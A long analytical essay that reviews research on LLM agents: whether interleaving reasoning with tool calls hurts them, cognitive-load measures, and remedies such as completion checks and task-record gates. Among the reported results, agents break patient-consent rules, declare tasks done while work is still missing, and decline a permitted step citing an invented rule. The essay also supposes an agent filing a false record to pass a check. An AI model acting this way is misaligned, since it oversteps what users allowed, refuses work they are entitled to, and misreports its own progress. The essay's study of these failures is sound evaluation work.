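On ALFWorld, thoughts made a difference of only seven games out of 134 for this newer model, much less than for the model in the original ReAct experiments. On ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent did better without thoughts. The ScienceWorld result is imprecise because it rests on ten successes without thoughts and three with them, in 60 episodes. On WebShop, partial credit averaged 57.6 without thoughts and 21.7 with them, a much bigger difference than in full success. This may be because more of the ReAct agents used up their 15 steps before buying anything.

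Written thoughts can therefore do harm. The agent that beat ReAct here, though, wrote no reasoning at all, and it also outscored AdaPlanner, which did plan, on all four benchmarks. The result is evidence against ReAct's thoughts on these two tasks, but not evidence that an agent should think first and act later.

### Which tasks suit which design

Sub-goals helped most on tasks whose steps had to come in a strict order. With Llama on ScienceWorld, ReflAct solved none of the boiling tasks and 6% of the paint-mixing tasks, while SGG-ReflAct solved 56% and 61%. Some groups of tasks had as few as nine episodes, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. On questions about animals' lifespans, which need only two actions in order, the sub-goals seemed to hurt performance. Success fell from 67% to 53%, perhaps because the planner always wrote four sub-goals.

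The plan also has to name the right operations. For melting tasks, the planner sometimes wrote a sub-goal such as "change its state to liquid", which repeats the goal and never mentions heat. Llama earned partial credit in 14 of 18 freezing and melting episodes but solved none. When Jung and Jung told the planner to include the physical operation, GPT-4o's success on such tasks rose by up to 16.7 points. Searching more candidate plans didn't help in the same way, since the candidates tended to omit that operation too.

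ReAct looks better suited to jobs where each result determines the next step, provided that the agent can tell when to stop looking. A separate planner is most likely to be worth adding when tools return a lot of text or the developer has no worked examples, but it can waste effort on simple questions. Molinari and Ciravegna saw theirs repeatedly load the same database and make unnecessary checks.

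The refund task has features of both kinds. The order of the steps is fixed, because the shop can't record a refund it hasn't paid, but nobody knows in advance that the card has expired. An agent that keeps a short list of sub-goals and checks it between calls seems better suited to the task than a pure version of either design.

### Six models and an interaction term

The second premise concerns the model itself. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* describes Capability Effect Attribution (LEAS in the paper's first version), a way to measure whether the two skills interfere when a model learns them together. The researchers applied it mainly to small Qwen and Llama models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to answer questions with a search engine.

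The method divides everything the model writes into two types. Text inside a search call counts as tool use and the rest counts as reasoning. The researchers then compare six variants of the same model:

1. the base model, with no further training;
2. a model trained only on its reasoning text;
3. a model trained only on its search calls;
4. a model trained on both, as usual;
5. a hybrid in which the base model reasons and the search-trained model writes the calls;
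6. a hybrid in which the reasoning-trained model reasons and the base model writes the calls.

Each variant answers each question 50 times. If a variant is right a share *s* of the time, its score is *z* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which is zero at 50% and rises steeply near 100%. The method treats each score as a sum of effects: one each for the base model, tool use and reasoning, and one for each pair of these that shares parameters. That makes six unknowns and six equations for every question, so the effects have an exact solution. The important one is the interaction between reasoning and tool use. Solving the equations gives

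λ₂₃ = *z*(both) − *z*(reasoning only) − *z*(tool use only) + *z*(base).

This term depends only on the first four models because the two hybrids drop out. It was negative for most questions, across three different models and several question sets. The researchers take this as evidence that the skills interfere with each other.

A negative value, however, means only that the combined improvement is smaller than the sum of the two separate improvements on the *z* scale. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and each single-skill model 60% of the time. If the improvements added up on that scale, the model with both skills would reach 90%. If it reaches 80% instead, the interaction is about −0.8, even though it is still the best of the four models.

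The interaction can be negative even when joint training doesn't reduce accuracy, so its sign is poor evidence of harm. Suppose the base model is right half the time, so its *z* is zero, and the other three models are right in all 50 attempts. The researchers adjust perfect scores slightly to keep *z* finite, so all three get the same maximum score, *M*. The interaction is then *M* − *M* − *M* + 0 = −*M*, which is strongly negative even though the jointly trained model is perfect. Negative values were concentrated on high-accuracy questions that either skill could handle alone, where this ceiling on scores matters most.

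### Why perpendicular gradients need not conflict

The researchers also looked for a mechanism by comparing training gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve its results fastest. They computed one gradient from the reasoning text and another from the search calls. Gradients of the same type pointed in similar directions across runs, but the two types were nearly perpendicular to each other. The researchers conclude that joint training has to move the model in a compromise direction that is not ideal for either skill.

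A model with two parameters shows why this doesn't follow directly. Let the reasoning gradient be *g*ᵣ = (1, 0) and the tool-use gradient be *g*ₜ = (0, 1). To first order, a small step *d* improves reasoning by *g*ᵣ · *d* and tool use by *g*ₜ · *d*. Training on reasoning alone takes the step *d* = η(1, 0), where η is a small number, and improves reasoning by η. Training on both takes the step *d* = η(1, 1), which improves tool use by η and still improves reasoning by η.

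If the training method averages the gradients instead of adding them, each skill improves half as fast, but a larger step makes up for that. The skills conflict only if their gradients point partly against each other. With *g*ₜ = (−0.6, 0.8), the joint step is η(0.4, 0.8), and reasoning improves by only 0.4η.

Updates along perpendicular gradients can still interfere with each other when steps are not small. Suppose reasoning performance is *x* − 2*xy*, where *x* and *y* are the two parameters, both starting at zero. The reasoning gradient at the start is (1, 0), as before. A step to (0.1, 0) improves reasoning by 0.1, but a step to (0.1, 0.1) improves it by only 0.08. The angle between the gradients gives no information about this kind of loss. Two unrelated directions in a space of billions of parameters are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so finding perpendicular gradients is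 mainly evidence that writing a search query and reasoning about the results are different skills.

### Training the skills separately

The best evidence for competition comes from the proposed remedy, DART. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters. One is active while the model reasons and the other while it writes a tool call, so training one skill can't disturb the training of the other. The table shows average accuracy on question-answering benchmarks.

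| Model | Joint training | Separate adapters | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 30.3% | 40.5% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 39.9% | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0% | 41.6% | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 42.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.3% | 46.4% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 48.0% | 49.7% | 1.7 |

A single adapter with as many trainable parameters as DART's two combined did about as well as ordinary joint training, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. DART performed almost as well as a system of two entirely separate models. It also gave better answers than the jointly trained model when both worked from the same retrieved passages, which suggests that joint training had hurt reasoning as well as search. The gain was smaller for writing database queries, from 71.6% to 73.1%.

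So some competition during training is likely, at least in small models. The gain from separate adapters was mostly smaller for models that did better to begin with, and the largest model here is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so we don't know whether they would help a leading model.

DART, the method in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, gives reasoning and tool use separate parameters, but the agent still interleaves reasoning and searching in one transcript. FlowBench's staged agents split the transcript and the tools between two phases but use the same model parameters in both. Competition between skills during training therefore can't explain the benefit of staging, because any damage it did to the model would affect both the staged and the interleaved agents.

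### Solving problems with and without code

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested for interference while the model is working. They gave three small models 500 maths problems in two versions, one telling the model to reason only in words and the other encouraging it to run Python code along the way. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged how many of five attempts at each problem took a sound approach, ignoring small arithmetic slips.

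The models generally took sound approaches less often with code, by 2 to 18 percentage points depending on difficulty. The drop was largest on fairly easy problems and smaller on the hardest ones. Qwen3-4B, the only one of the three models trained to reason at length before answering, was an exception and did better on average with code. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the load of writing code, running it and using the output.

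If load were the cause, performance should probably have dropped most on the hardest problems. A simpler explanation is that access to code leads a weak model to choose a worse method. In the paper's example, the model has to add three high powers of a matrix. The neat solution is to notice that the matrix cubed is −1 times the identity matrix. With code available, the model instead tries to diagonalise the matrix, and the output is a message that this is impossible. The message is wrong, because the matrix has two distinct complex eigenvalues and so can be diagonalised. The model may have made up the output. Either way, it went wrong after choosing an indirect method and believing a false result, both of which can happen without overload.

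The researchers then split the work between a reasoning agent and a helper that explains the code's output in two sentences. They report an average accuracy of 55.9% for the trained pair and 50.0% for the best single agent. But the five benchmark scores in the same table average 43.5% for the pair and 46.0% for the single agent. The pair was slightly ahead on the two largest benchmarks and behind on the three smallest, where a few points amount to only one or two problems. On these figures, separating the roles made little difference.

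### Keeping and deleting old reasoning

MiniMax (2026) reports "consistent gains" from keeping earlier reasoning in the context of its M2 models, especially in long web searches and software engineering. It trained these models specifically to interleave reasoning with action. In each run (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, *r*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂, …), the model reasons, acts and observes the result in turn, and the harness sends back all the earlier reasoning with each new request. MiniMax compared this with a version that removed the earlier reasoning every time. If a growing mixture of thoughts, calls and results overloads an agent, removing the old thoughts should have helped.

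MiniMax gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The M2 models also learned from runs that contained their earlier reasoning, so removing it puts them in a situation they weren't trained for. Even in MiniMax's own web search tests, the harness discards all the model's replies and tool results once they take up 30% of the context window.

A much larger experiment from October 2026 seems to contradict MiniMax. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues deleted parts of the transcript while coding agents were working. They used two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 100 real software problems. They tested 42 configurations, varying what they deleted (reasoning, tool output or whole turns), how much, when, and whether they removed complete passages or scattered tokens. Including undisturbed runs for comparison,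 the experiment had 9,400 runs.

Half of the configurations left the two most recent turns intact. In 37 of the 42 tests of these configurations (21 on each agent), the number of solved problems did not fall significantly. Deleting reasoning usually made no clear difference, even when the researchers removed all of it, but deleting tool output did more harm. The other half of the configurations deleted material before the model's next step, and in 19 of 42 tests the agent solved significantly fewer problems.

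With only 100 problems, a loss of several could easily go undetected, so the 37 results don't prove that old reasoning is useless. They are stronger evidence against the idea of overload. Deleting text with a delay produced five significant losses and no significant gains. If old thoughts had been overloading the agents, removing them should have improved at least some results.

When the researchers deleted tool output, the agents also reread the same material to replace it, at up to 7.5 times the normal rate, or 10.6 times when the deletion was immediate. Runs became longer in half of the tests that delayed the deletion. Under typical pricing, changing an old turn cancels the discount for recently processed text on everything after it. As a result, none of the 42 tests with a delay reduced the estimated cost, and 26 cost significantly more than leaving the transcript alone.

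How much recent reasoning the agents kept explains most of the apparent conflict between the two sources. MiniMax removed all earlier reasoning, including the thought that led to the last call, while the coding agents that did well without their old reasoning kept their last two turns. Both results make sense if an agent needs its most recent thoughts to interpret a tool's output, and older thoughts matter less once it has acted on them. The MD5 experiment, in which the model failed without its reasoning from earlier calls, is also consistent with this.

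The kind of task probably matters as well. A coding agent can see its past decisions by reopening the files it has edited. An agent comparing claims from 50 web pages may have its conclusions only in its reasoning, so it loses more information if that reasoning is removed. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues did not test tasks of that kind, and MiniMax reports especially large gains on them.

Neither source covers a second deliverable. In the refund task, the instruction to file a record stays in the transcript even if the harness deletes the agent's thoughts. But if the agent wrote "file the record after the refund" in its first thought, deleting that thought might remove a useful reminder. This would be easy to test by deleting only the thoughts that mention the record and counting how often the agent fails to file it.

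### Which version of the claim survives

The evidence does not support the broad claim that agents fail because they alternate reasoning with tool calls. The household robot that alternated most did best, planning first gave no consistent advantage in the text games, and deleting old reasoning did not measurably help coding agents. Poor or unnecessary thoughts can hurt an agent, as they seem to have done on WebShop, but the problem is the thoughts themselves rather than their placement between actions.

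Small models learn reasoning and tool use somewhat better with separate parameters for each. Sharing parameters may therefore make an agent weaker at both, but it doesn't explain why an agent would pay a refund correctly and then fail to record it.

The claim about deliverables is better supported. When an agent has to produce two deliverables in one run and can see the tools for both, some combinations of model and design neglect one of them. The clearest case is FlowBench, where four of the five models completed far fewer executions when they planned first and also had to build a graph. The agents that lost the most therefore did their reasoning in advance. It is still unclear whether the second deliverable or its tools caused the loss.

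## Is cognitive burden a measurable limit?

If cognitive burden explains why an agent neglects one of two deliverables, the two together must need more of some resource than the model has. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. Intrinsic load comes from the material and grows with the number of elements a person must relate to each other. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, such as confusing wording. As *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises it, the loads add up, and people process information less well once the total exceeds their working memory capacity.

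For the theory to apply to a language model, the model must have a limited resource, its tasks must share that resource, and it must fail when the resource runs out. Psychologists test whether tasks share a resource by giving people two at once. In the operation span task, a person checks whether (3 × 4) + 11 equals 20, memorises a word, and moves on to the next sum. If harder sums make people forget more words, the two tasks probably compete for a limited resource. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) adapts this approach to language models.

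### A formula for load

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to calculate the load of tool-use tasks. Their benchmark, ToolLoad-Bench, has 500 tasks that require an average of 4.9 tool calls. They draw the correct solution to each task as a graph, with an arrow wherever a call depends on an earlier step. Each arrow has a weight:

*w* = *δ*(1 + *λI*),

where *δ* is the number of turns between the earlier step and the call that depends on it, *I* is the number of wrong items of the same type in the transcript, and *λ* sets how much those items matter. The intrinsic load is the sum of the weights. For the extraneous load, Gemini 2.5 Pro rates how ambiguous each request is and how distracting the unneeded tools are.

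Suppose the refund agent found the customer's card two turns ago, and the transcript also contains one wrong card. If *λ* is 0.5, the arrow from the look-up to the refund has a weight of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Without the wrong card, the weight would be 2.

The total load *L* is the intrinsic load plus a weighted extraneous load. Wang and colleagues then fit two numbers, *k* and *b*, to each model's results:

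accuracy ≈ exp(−(*kL* + *b*)).

A higher *k* means accuracy falls faster as load rises. GPT-4o has a *k* of 0.067, so ten more units of load multiply its accuracy by exp(−0.67), or about 0.51. For xLAM2-32B, a model trained specifically for multi-turn tool use, *k* is 0.034 and the factor is 0.71.

The other number, *b*, should determine the accuracy at zero load, but the published values can't be right. GPT-4o's *b* of 1.71 implies 18% accuracy at zero load, yet the model completed 68% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also make an error in the derivation. They multiply the success rates of the separate calls, each of which includes *b*, so the formula for a task with *n* calls should contain *nb* instead of *b*.

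Even a corrected formula would not show that tasks share a resource, because it treats the calls as independent. Under this assumption, requiring the agent to file a record after paying a refund lowers the chance that it completes the whole task, through ordinary compounding of errors, but does not change the chance that it pays the refund. The formula cannot represent an agent that fails to pay the refund because it also has to file a record.

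Wang and colleagues also report "performance cliffs", where accuracy collapses as load increases. When they divided the tasks into thirds by intrinsic load, only xLAM2-32B stayed above 60% accuracy in the highest third. But three averages can't show whether accuracy falls suddenly or gradually, and the formula describes a smooth decline, in which each unit of load reduces accuracy by the same proportion. Their statistical tests found no significant mismatch between this curve and the results of any of the nine models, which is weak evidence for the curve and doesn't support a sudden limit.

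The load score is also partly circular, because it is based on some of the failures it should predict. Wang and colleagues set the weight of extraneous load separately for each model, using how much each kind of load had lowered that model's accuracy.

### Cognitive bandwidth

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of telling an agent what it can do. The first lists every available action, such as "put the mug on the shelf". The second gives the agent templates, called schemas, such as "put [object] on [object]", and lets it fill in the objects. A list can be long to read, while a schema leaves more for the agent to work out.

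In the household game ALFWorld, which offers about 35 actions at a time, 16 models scored an average of 33.4 points higher with the list. In ScienceWorld, which offers about 500, they scored 8.1 points higher with schemas, and 13 of the 16 did better that way. (Two models have identical ScienceWorld scores in the results table, which may be a copying error, but removing one of them would barely change the average.)

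The better choice therefore switches from the list to schemas somewhere between 35 and 500 actions, although the two games differ in other ways too. To isolate the effect of list length, Xu and colleagues added useless actions to ALFWorld until the list had 1,024 entries. Success fell as the list grew, and schemas could become the better choice for models that filled them in well, such as Kimi-K2. For DeepSeek-V3, which solved only 7% of games with schemas, the list remained better even at 1,024 entries.

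Xu and colleagues explain these results by supposing that each model has a fixed bandwidth *B*, and that each stage of its work, such as reading the list or filling in a schema, imposes a load. The agent fails when

Σ *L*(stage) > *B*.

They call this a "conceptual scaffold" and do not measure *B* or the loads. As it stands, the inequality can describe any failure, because one can always say afterwards that the load was too high. It can also describe any improvement, because they allow training to reduce the load of a stage. They suggest that training on tool use over several turns helps with schemas more than long reasoning does. The same difference could also appear if the weaker models only lacked practice at filling in templates.

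### The same task with a different memory

Load scores like the one in ToolLoad-Bench are based on the assumption that a task's structure determines its difficulty. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, found that difficulty also depends on how the agent stores information. They built small workflows in which an agent must choose the right option at each operation, using values that change as the work proceeds. Most of their agents were simple programs with known limitations, so the researchers knew why each one failed.

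One program could store only two values. It completed every eight-operation task when the software repeated the current values after each step, but only about 1% of those with eight values to track and no repetition. This result alone suggests a capacity limit, but the programs' methods also seemed to matter. In 16-operation tasks without repetition, the same program never succeeded, while another solved them all by working out its choices before it started. Offering more options at each operation hurt a program that checked them one by one, but not one that had made an index.

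Other failures had nothing to do with memory. In one version, the software changed the values at random after every operation without showing the new ones. With four options and eight operations, an agent could work out the first choice but, whatever its capacity, had to guess the other seven, so its chance of success was at most 1 in 4⁷, or 1 in 16,384.

Anand and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-6 Luna, which completed six of the eight workflows in which the software repeated the current values and two of the eight in which it didn't. They draw no general conclusions from so few runs, but the difference suggests that when an agent seems overloaded, it is useful to repeat the current state and see whether the failures disappear.

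### Looking for the limit in the model

Another approach is to increase one kind of load until the model fails. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The rules were equally simple and independent of each other, so the number of rules was a clean measure of load. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Even the lower figure is far more than two objectives, though replacing a word is much easier than building a workflow graph.

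Models also decline in different ways. Kutomanov describes the IFScale benchmark, which asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a point and then got worse quickly, as one would expect from a capacity limit. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o declined quickly from the start. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) applies the word-replacement method to seven models and reports that the number of rules hardly affected one of them within the range tested.

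Dai and Fan found the sharpest limit by measuring how many identical items 205 models could count. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Among 24 models, those with higher limits could also complete longer software tasks, even after the researchers controlled for general capability. Their experiment with a second task gave only limited evidence of a shared capacity.

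But the limit depends on the format. One leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with a different separator. Counting identical items is also unusual because the running total doesn't appear in the text. When three models could write down the current value, they handled other tasks at up to several times their counting limits. The instruction to file a refund record is already written down, so a limit on silent counting gives little reason to expect an agent to forget it.

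Gupta and colleagues trained a small network to tell high-load prompts from low-load ones using 30 measurements of the model's internal activity, taken before the model answers. The network scored 0.999 at detecting prompts with an extra task, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

However, the score doesn't track how much a prompt lowers accuracy. The extra tasks lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points. Prompts that left a detail for the model to infer lowered it by 36.9 points on questions about chains of facts, and by less on the other two kinds of problem, yet the network scored only 0.705 at detecting these prompts. The network seems to detect whether a prompt contains an extra task rather than measure whether the model has the capacity for one.

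### Three other explanations

An agent could leave out a deliverable because it has learned to stop when the main job looks done, because it doesn't know how much the second objective matters, or because it is bad at the second task. Each of these explanations predicts different behavior than a capacity limit would.

| Explanation | Test | Result if it is right | Result if capacity is the limit |
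|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of stopping | Make both jobs short and easy | The agent still stops early | Omissions become rare |
| Unclear priority | State the priority clearly and keep the work the same | Omissions fall | Omissions barely change |
| Lack of skill | Assign only the second task | The agent still fails | The agent succeeds |

There is good evidence that agents stop too soon. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent must help a patient get care, for example by arranging a new walker. Of the 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished, and 21% reached the limit of 150 actions. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 46 steps on average, and none of its incomplete runs reached the limit. But the software did not list the required outcomes, so some agents may have stopped because they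 lacked information about what was missing.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives a clearer example of stopping under a light load. Qwen3.7-Max had a research task with several stages. After four turns and about a minute, it had written a hypothesis but run no experiments. It announced that it was stopping and said it was ready for its next instruction. A single case can't show how common this is, but such a short run is unlikely to have overloaded the model.

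Ending a task correctly also seems to be a separate ability from doing the work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested 20 models in simulated houses, where they had to complete a task and then report on it correctly. Models about equally good at the physical task differed by up to 19.7 points in overall success.

Training can create a habit of stopping early, but removing the habit doesn't always help. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a web agent trained on very short exercises began to end longer tasks early. On one benchmark, its median run fell from 80 steps to 9. After the researchers trained it without the final "done" step of each exercise, it no longer stopped early, but it completed 34.4% of new tasks, compared with 39.2% before, a difference that could easily be chance. Even when this agent kept going, it couldn't do the rest of the work. In FlowBench, by contrast, a reminder recovered many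 of the missing graphs.

Unclear instructions also explain some failures, as the firmer prompts in the trading simulation showed. In BABA-Bench, agents had to get the patient's permission before sharing records or arranging care. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 28% broke at least one of the rules. In one case, the agent remembered to ask for consent but applied it too broadly. The patient let it contact his primary care office, and it cited that consent when it booked him an appointment at a wheelchair clinic.

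These errors don't look like the result of general overload. When a model missed a permission in a case, it usually did so again in at least one of its other two runs. In runs that reached every outcome, the first permission error typically came 42% of the way through, well before the agent ran short of actions. In seven hard cases, agents reached every outcome in 52 runs but broke a rule in all of them, almost always missing the same permission. Rule-breaking did rise from 11% of successful runs in the easiest cases to 45% in the hardest, as expected if load caused the errors, but the harder cases also tended to require more permissions.

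The strongest evidence for lack of skill comes from a test in which Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a safe sequence of steps for each case. The share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The agents still had to produce all the outcomes and follow all the rules in one run, so handling them together was not too much for them. They mostly lacked the ability to find a safe sequence themselves. However, the supplied steps may have helped by removing the burden of planning, so this test can't rule out the load explanation.

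ToolLoad-Bench also suggests that skill matters. The specially trained xLAM2-32B completed 78.8% of the tasks, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size, completed 55.2%. In FlowBench, the smaller models often built wrong graphs even when building the graph was their only remaining job.

None of this rules out a shared capacity. In TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same context length, models were more likely to give a reminder when it was due if they also solved the accompanying maths problem. They suggest that reminders depend on spare reasoning capacity. But this is a correlation, and a model that is following a conversation well may do better at both tasks.

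### Stronger models and more reasoning

If agents fail because they run out of capacity, stronger models should lose fewer secondary objectives. The BABA-Bench results are mixed. Among runs that achieved every outcome, the last column below gives the share in which the agent broke a rule. I calculated it from the other two columns.

| Model | Every outcome | Every outcome and no broken rule | Share with a broken rule |
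|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 6.4% | 53% |

Claude Opus 5 reached every outcome in far more runs than GPT-5.6 Terra, but it broke rules in a larger share of those runs. This may be partly because it finished more of the hard cases, where rule-breaking is more common. Even so, being better at the main task doesn't guarantee that a model follows the other requirements.

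The FlowBench results are also mixed. Liu and colleagues write that the advantage of separate stages "remains stable" from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5. But with ReAct, separating the stages raised the pass rate only for Qwen3-8B, as one would expect if stronger models had more capacity for both jobs. With plan-first agents, the gain was about the same for both models (3.6 and 2.9 points), and both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

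Reasoning has a more consistent effect on whether models meet secondary requirements. When Vasudevan and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning, the share of fully correct runs fell from 29.8% to 10.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 17.0% for Muse Spark 1.2. The share of runs in which Muse Spark reached every outcome fell by only 8.5 points, so most of its loss came from failing to follow the rules.

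Reasoning may help mainly by giving a model a place to record and check its work, rather than by giving it more capacity. In counting experiments on 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on left the median counting limit unchanged, although the models typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. But when Dai and Fan asked models to track objects that swapped places, reasoning helped 12 of 13 models, and the typical limit rose 4.6-fold. A model can write down where each object is after every swap, but it can't usefully label one of many identical items. If this explanation is right, reasoning would help the refund agent when the agent uses it to reread its instructions before stopping.

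## Ways to keep every objective in force

Developers can use reminders, checks or a list of outstanding tasks to help an agent notice unfinished work before it stops. They can also reorganise the work so the agent has less to keep track of. Each remedy works better for some failures than for others, and several cause new failures.

### Reminders after signs of trouble

Reminders mainly help with forgetting. They recovered many missing graphs in FlowBench, but regular reminders caused false alarms in PM-Bench, so they have to come at the right moment.

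One approach is to intervene only when the agent seems to be in trouble. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested ToolPulse, software that monitors a coding agent's tool calls. If the agent makes the same call three times in a row, edits a file it hasn't opened, or repeats an error without having changed anything, ToolPulse adds a message about the problem to the agent's next input.

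The researchers ran three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks, with and without reminders. After a short reminder, the agents made a real correction in 67.8% of the cases that called for one. This fell to 59.2% when the reminder also gave standard advice, and to 56.1% when a second model wrote advice for the situation. The researchers didn't measure how often agents without reminders corrected themselves in similar situations, so it is unclear how many corrections the reminders caused.

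With short reminders, the number of working patches rose only from 101 to 105 out of 270. The agents fixed 15 bugs they had previously failed to fix and failed on 11 they had previously fixed, so the net gain could easily be chance. There were also many false alarms. ToolPulse's most common trigger was a series of similar-looking steps, and a judge model rejected 700 of its 1,841 alarms.

A trigger like this could help a refund agent that keeps trying an expired card. It would miss an agent that pays the refund and stops without filing the record, because nothing looks wrong until the run ends. Yang and colleagues' results can't show whether reminders prevent such omissions, since every agent in the study submitted a patch, with or without help.

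### Checks before the agent may stop

With a completion check, the harness searches the log for a payment confirmation and a filed record before it lets the refund agent's closing message end the run. If either is missing, the harness sends the agent a message identifying what is missing and lets it continue.

Ordinary software can run this check because both actions leave a confirmation. The check works even if a summary has dropped the instruction from the transcript. But it needs a limit on how many times it sends the agent back, and the agent needs a way to report that it can't finish. Otherwise, an agent that can't pay a refund might loop forever or file a false record to satisfy the check.

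A completion check is much harder to build when nobody has listed what the agent must do. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in software security. They use "obligation" to mean a required safety action that the agent has not performed. In one example, an agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but did not make the server reject expired sessions.

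Researchers let an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B work on 186 coding tasks until it first tried to stop, then compared several ways of continuing from there. With no further message, 12 solutions (6.5%) both worked and passed the security tests. Asking the agent to recheck for security problems raised this to 15 (8.1%), an increase that could be due to chance. When another model listed the missing obligations, the number rose to 23 (12.4%) with Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 (15.1%) with ObligationGuard, a small model the researchers had trained for this purpose.

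The general reminder may have had so little effect because the agent had not identified what was missing. The duty to reject expired sessions comes from general security practice, so an agent that overlooks it has not necessarily forgotten an instruction. Recording the refund is an explicit duty, so a general reminder might work better there.

Models are also poor at finding missing obligations. Feng and colleagues tested them on 120 finished runs, each with at least one missing. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49% of the obligations, the most of any existing model, and ObligationGuard found 58%. The average for five leading models fell from 58% when one obligation was missing to 24% when five were. It was 43% when at most four actions had passed since the first obligation arose, and 25% when more than 16 had. A model used as a checker therefore has some of the same difficulties as the agent it checks.

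Wrong or unnecessary messages can also do harm. ObligationGuard reported an obligation in 11% of the runs that had none, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 21%. In the coding experiment, 3 of the 51 working solutions stopped working after ObligationGuard's guidance, and one secure solution became insecure.

### Task records

A task record makes it easier to check for missing work by listing which steps are done, blocked, cancelled or still to do. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested how much control such a record should have over an agent.

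In the main test, a user gives the agent a plan, such as buying equipment in ten steps. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the prerequisites for others. The agent passes only if it makes no errors in the whole run. It must carry out each permitted step once when asked, refuse blocked or cancelled steps, and repeat a finished step only when explicitly told to.

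The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, the agent saw only the transcript. In the second, it also saw an accurate checklist with every message. In the third, software used a record to give the agent a direct instruction, such as not to redo a finished step. In the fourth, the agent got the same instruction, and a gate refused any action the record ruled out. The table shows the share of ten-step runs without an error.

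| What the agent got | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Direct instruction | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Without reasoning, the agents often failed to act on an accurate checklist, and a direct instruction helped much more. The gate helped more still, but this is less certain for Qwen3-235B. The main score counts a step as done even if the agent only cites the step's code while refusing to do it, and when the researchers allowed for this, the gate was no longer clearly better than the instruction for that model.

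A strong model may not need a record. Working from the transcript alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 longer projects when the user's plan did not say that each step should happen only once. After Zhang and colleagues added that rule, it completed all 32.

These results mostly concern repeated steps. In an earlier version of the test without the once-only rule, Qwen3-235B, given only the transcript, wrongly repeated a finished step in 43% of the cases where it could have, and omitted a permitted step in only 2%. The user also asked for each step when it was due, so the agents did not have to remember it on their own. A gate can stop the refund agent from filing a record twice or too early, but it can't make the agent file one.

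### When the record is wrong

A gate can cause omissions. Across 1,280 runs with the gate on Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to complete a permitted step 68 times. The record wrongly marked the step as blocked in 35 of these cases. In 21 of those 35, the agent tried to carry out the step correctly and the gate blocked it. In 17 of the other 33 cases, the agent declined a step it had been told to do, sometimes citing an invented rule. In the remaining 16, it entered a wrong code or order number.

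The wrong blocks came from errors the model made when it turned the user's plan into a record. In 16 cases, it left out the code that confirms a step, so that step could never count as done and the next one stayed blocked. In 15, it still listed a cancelled step as a requirement, and in the other four it made steps depend on each other in a circle. The refund shop could have a similar problem if its record covered only card payments. After a refund to a bank account, the record would still show the refund as unpaid, and the gate would block the agent from filing its report.

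A simple check of the record for these three defects flagged every run with such an omission. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the logs that, in the sets of runs they could compare, relying on instructions alone in flagged runs would have reduced omissions from 39 to 31 without lowering overall success.

The software can also match the user's words to the wrong step. After a different model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to 97.6%. Because one wrong match can ruin a run, success fell further, from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with instructions alone. Success with only the transcript or the checklist did not clearly change.

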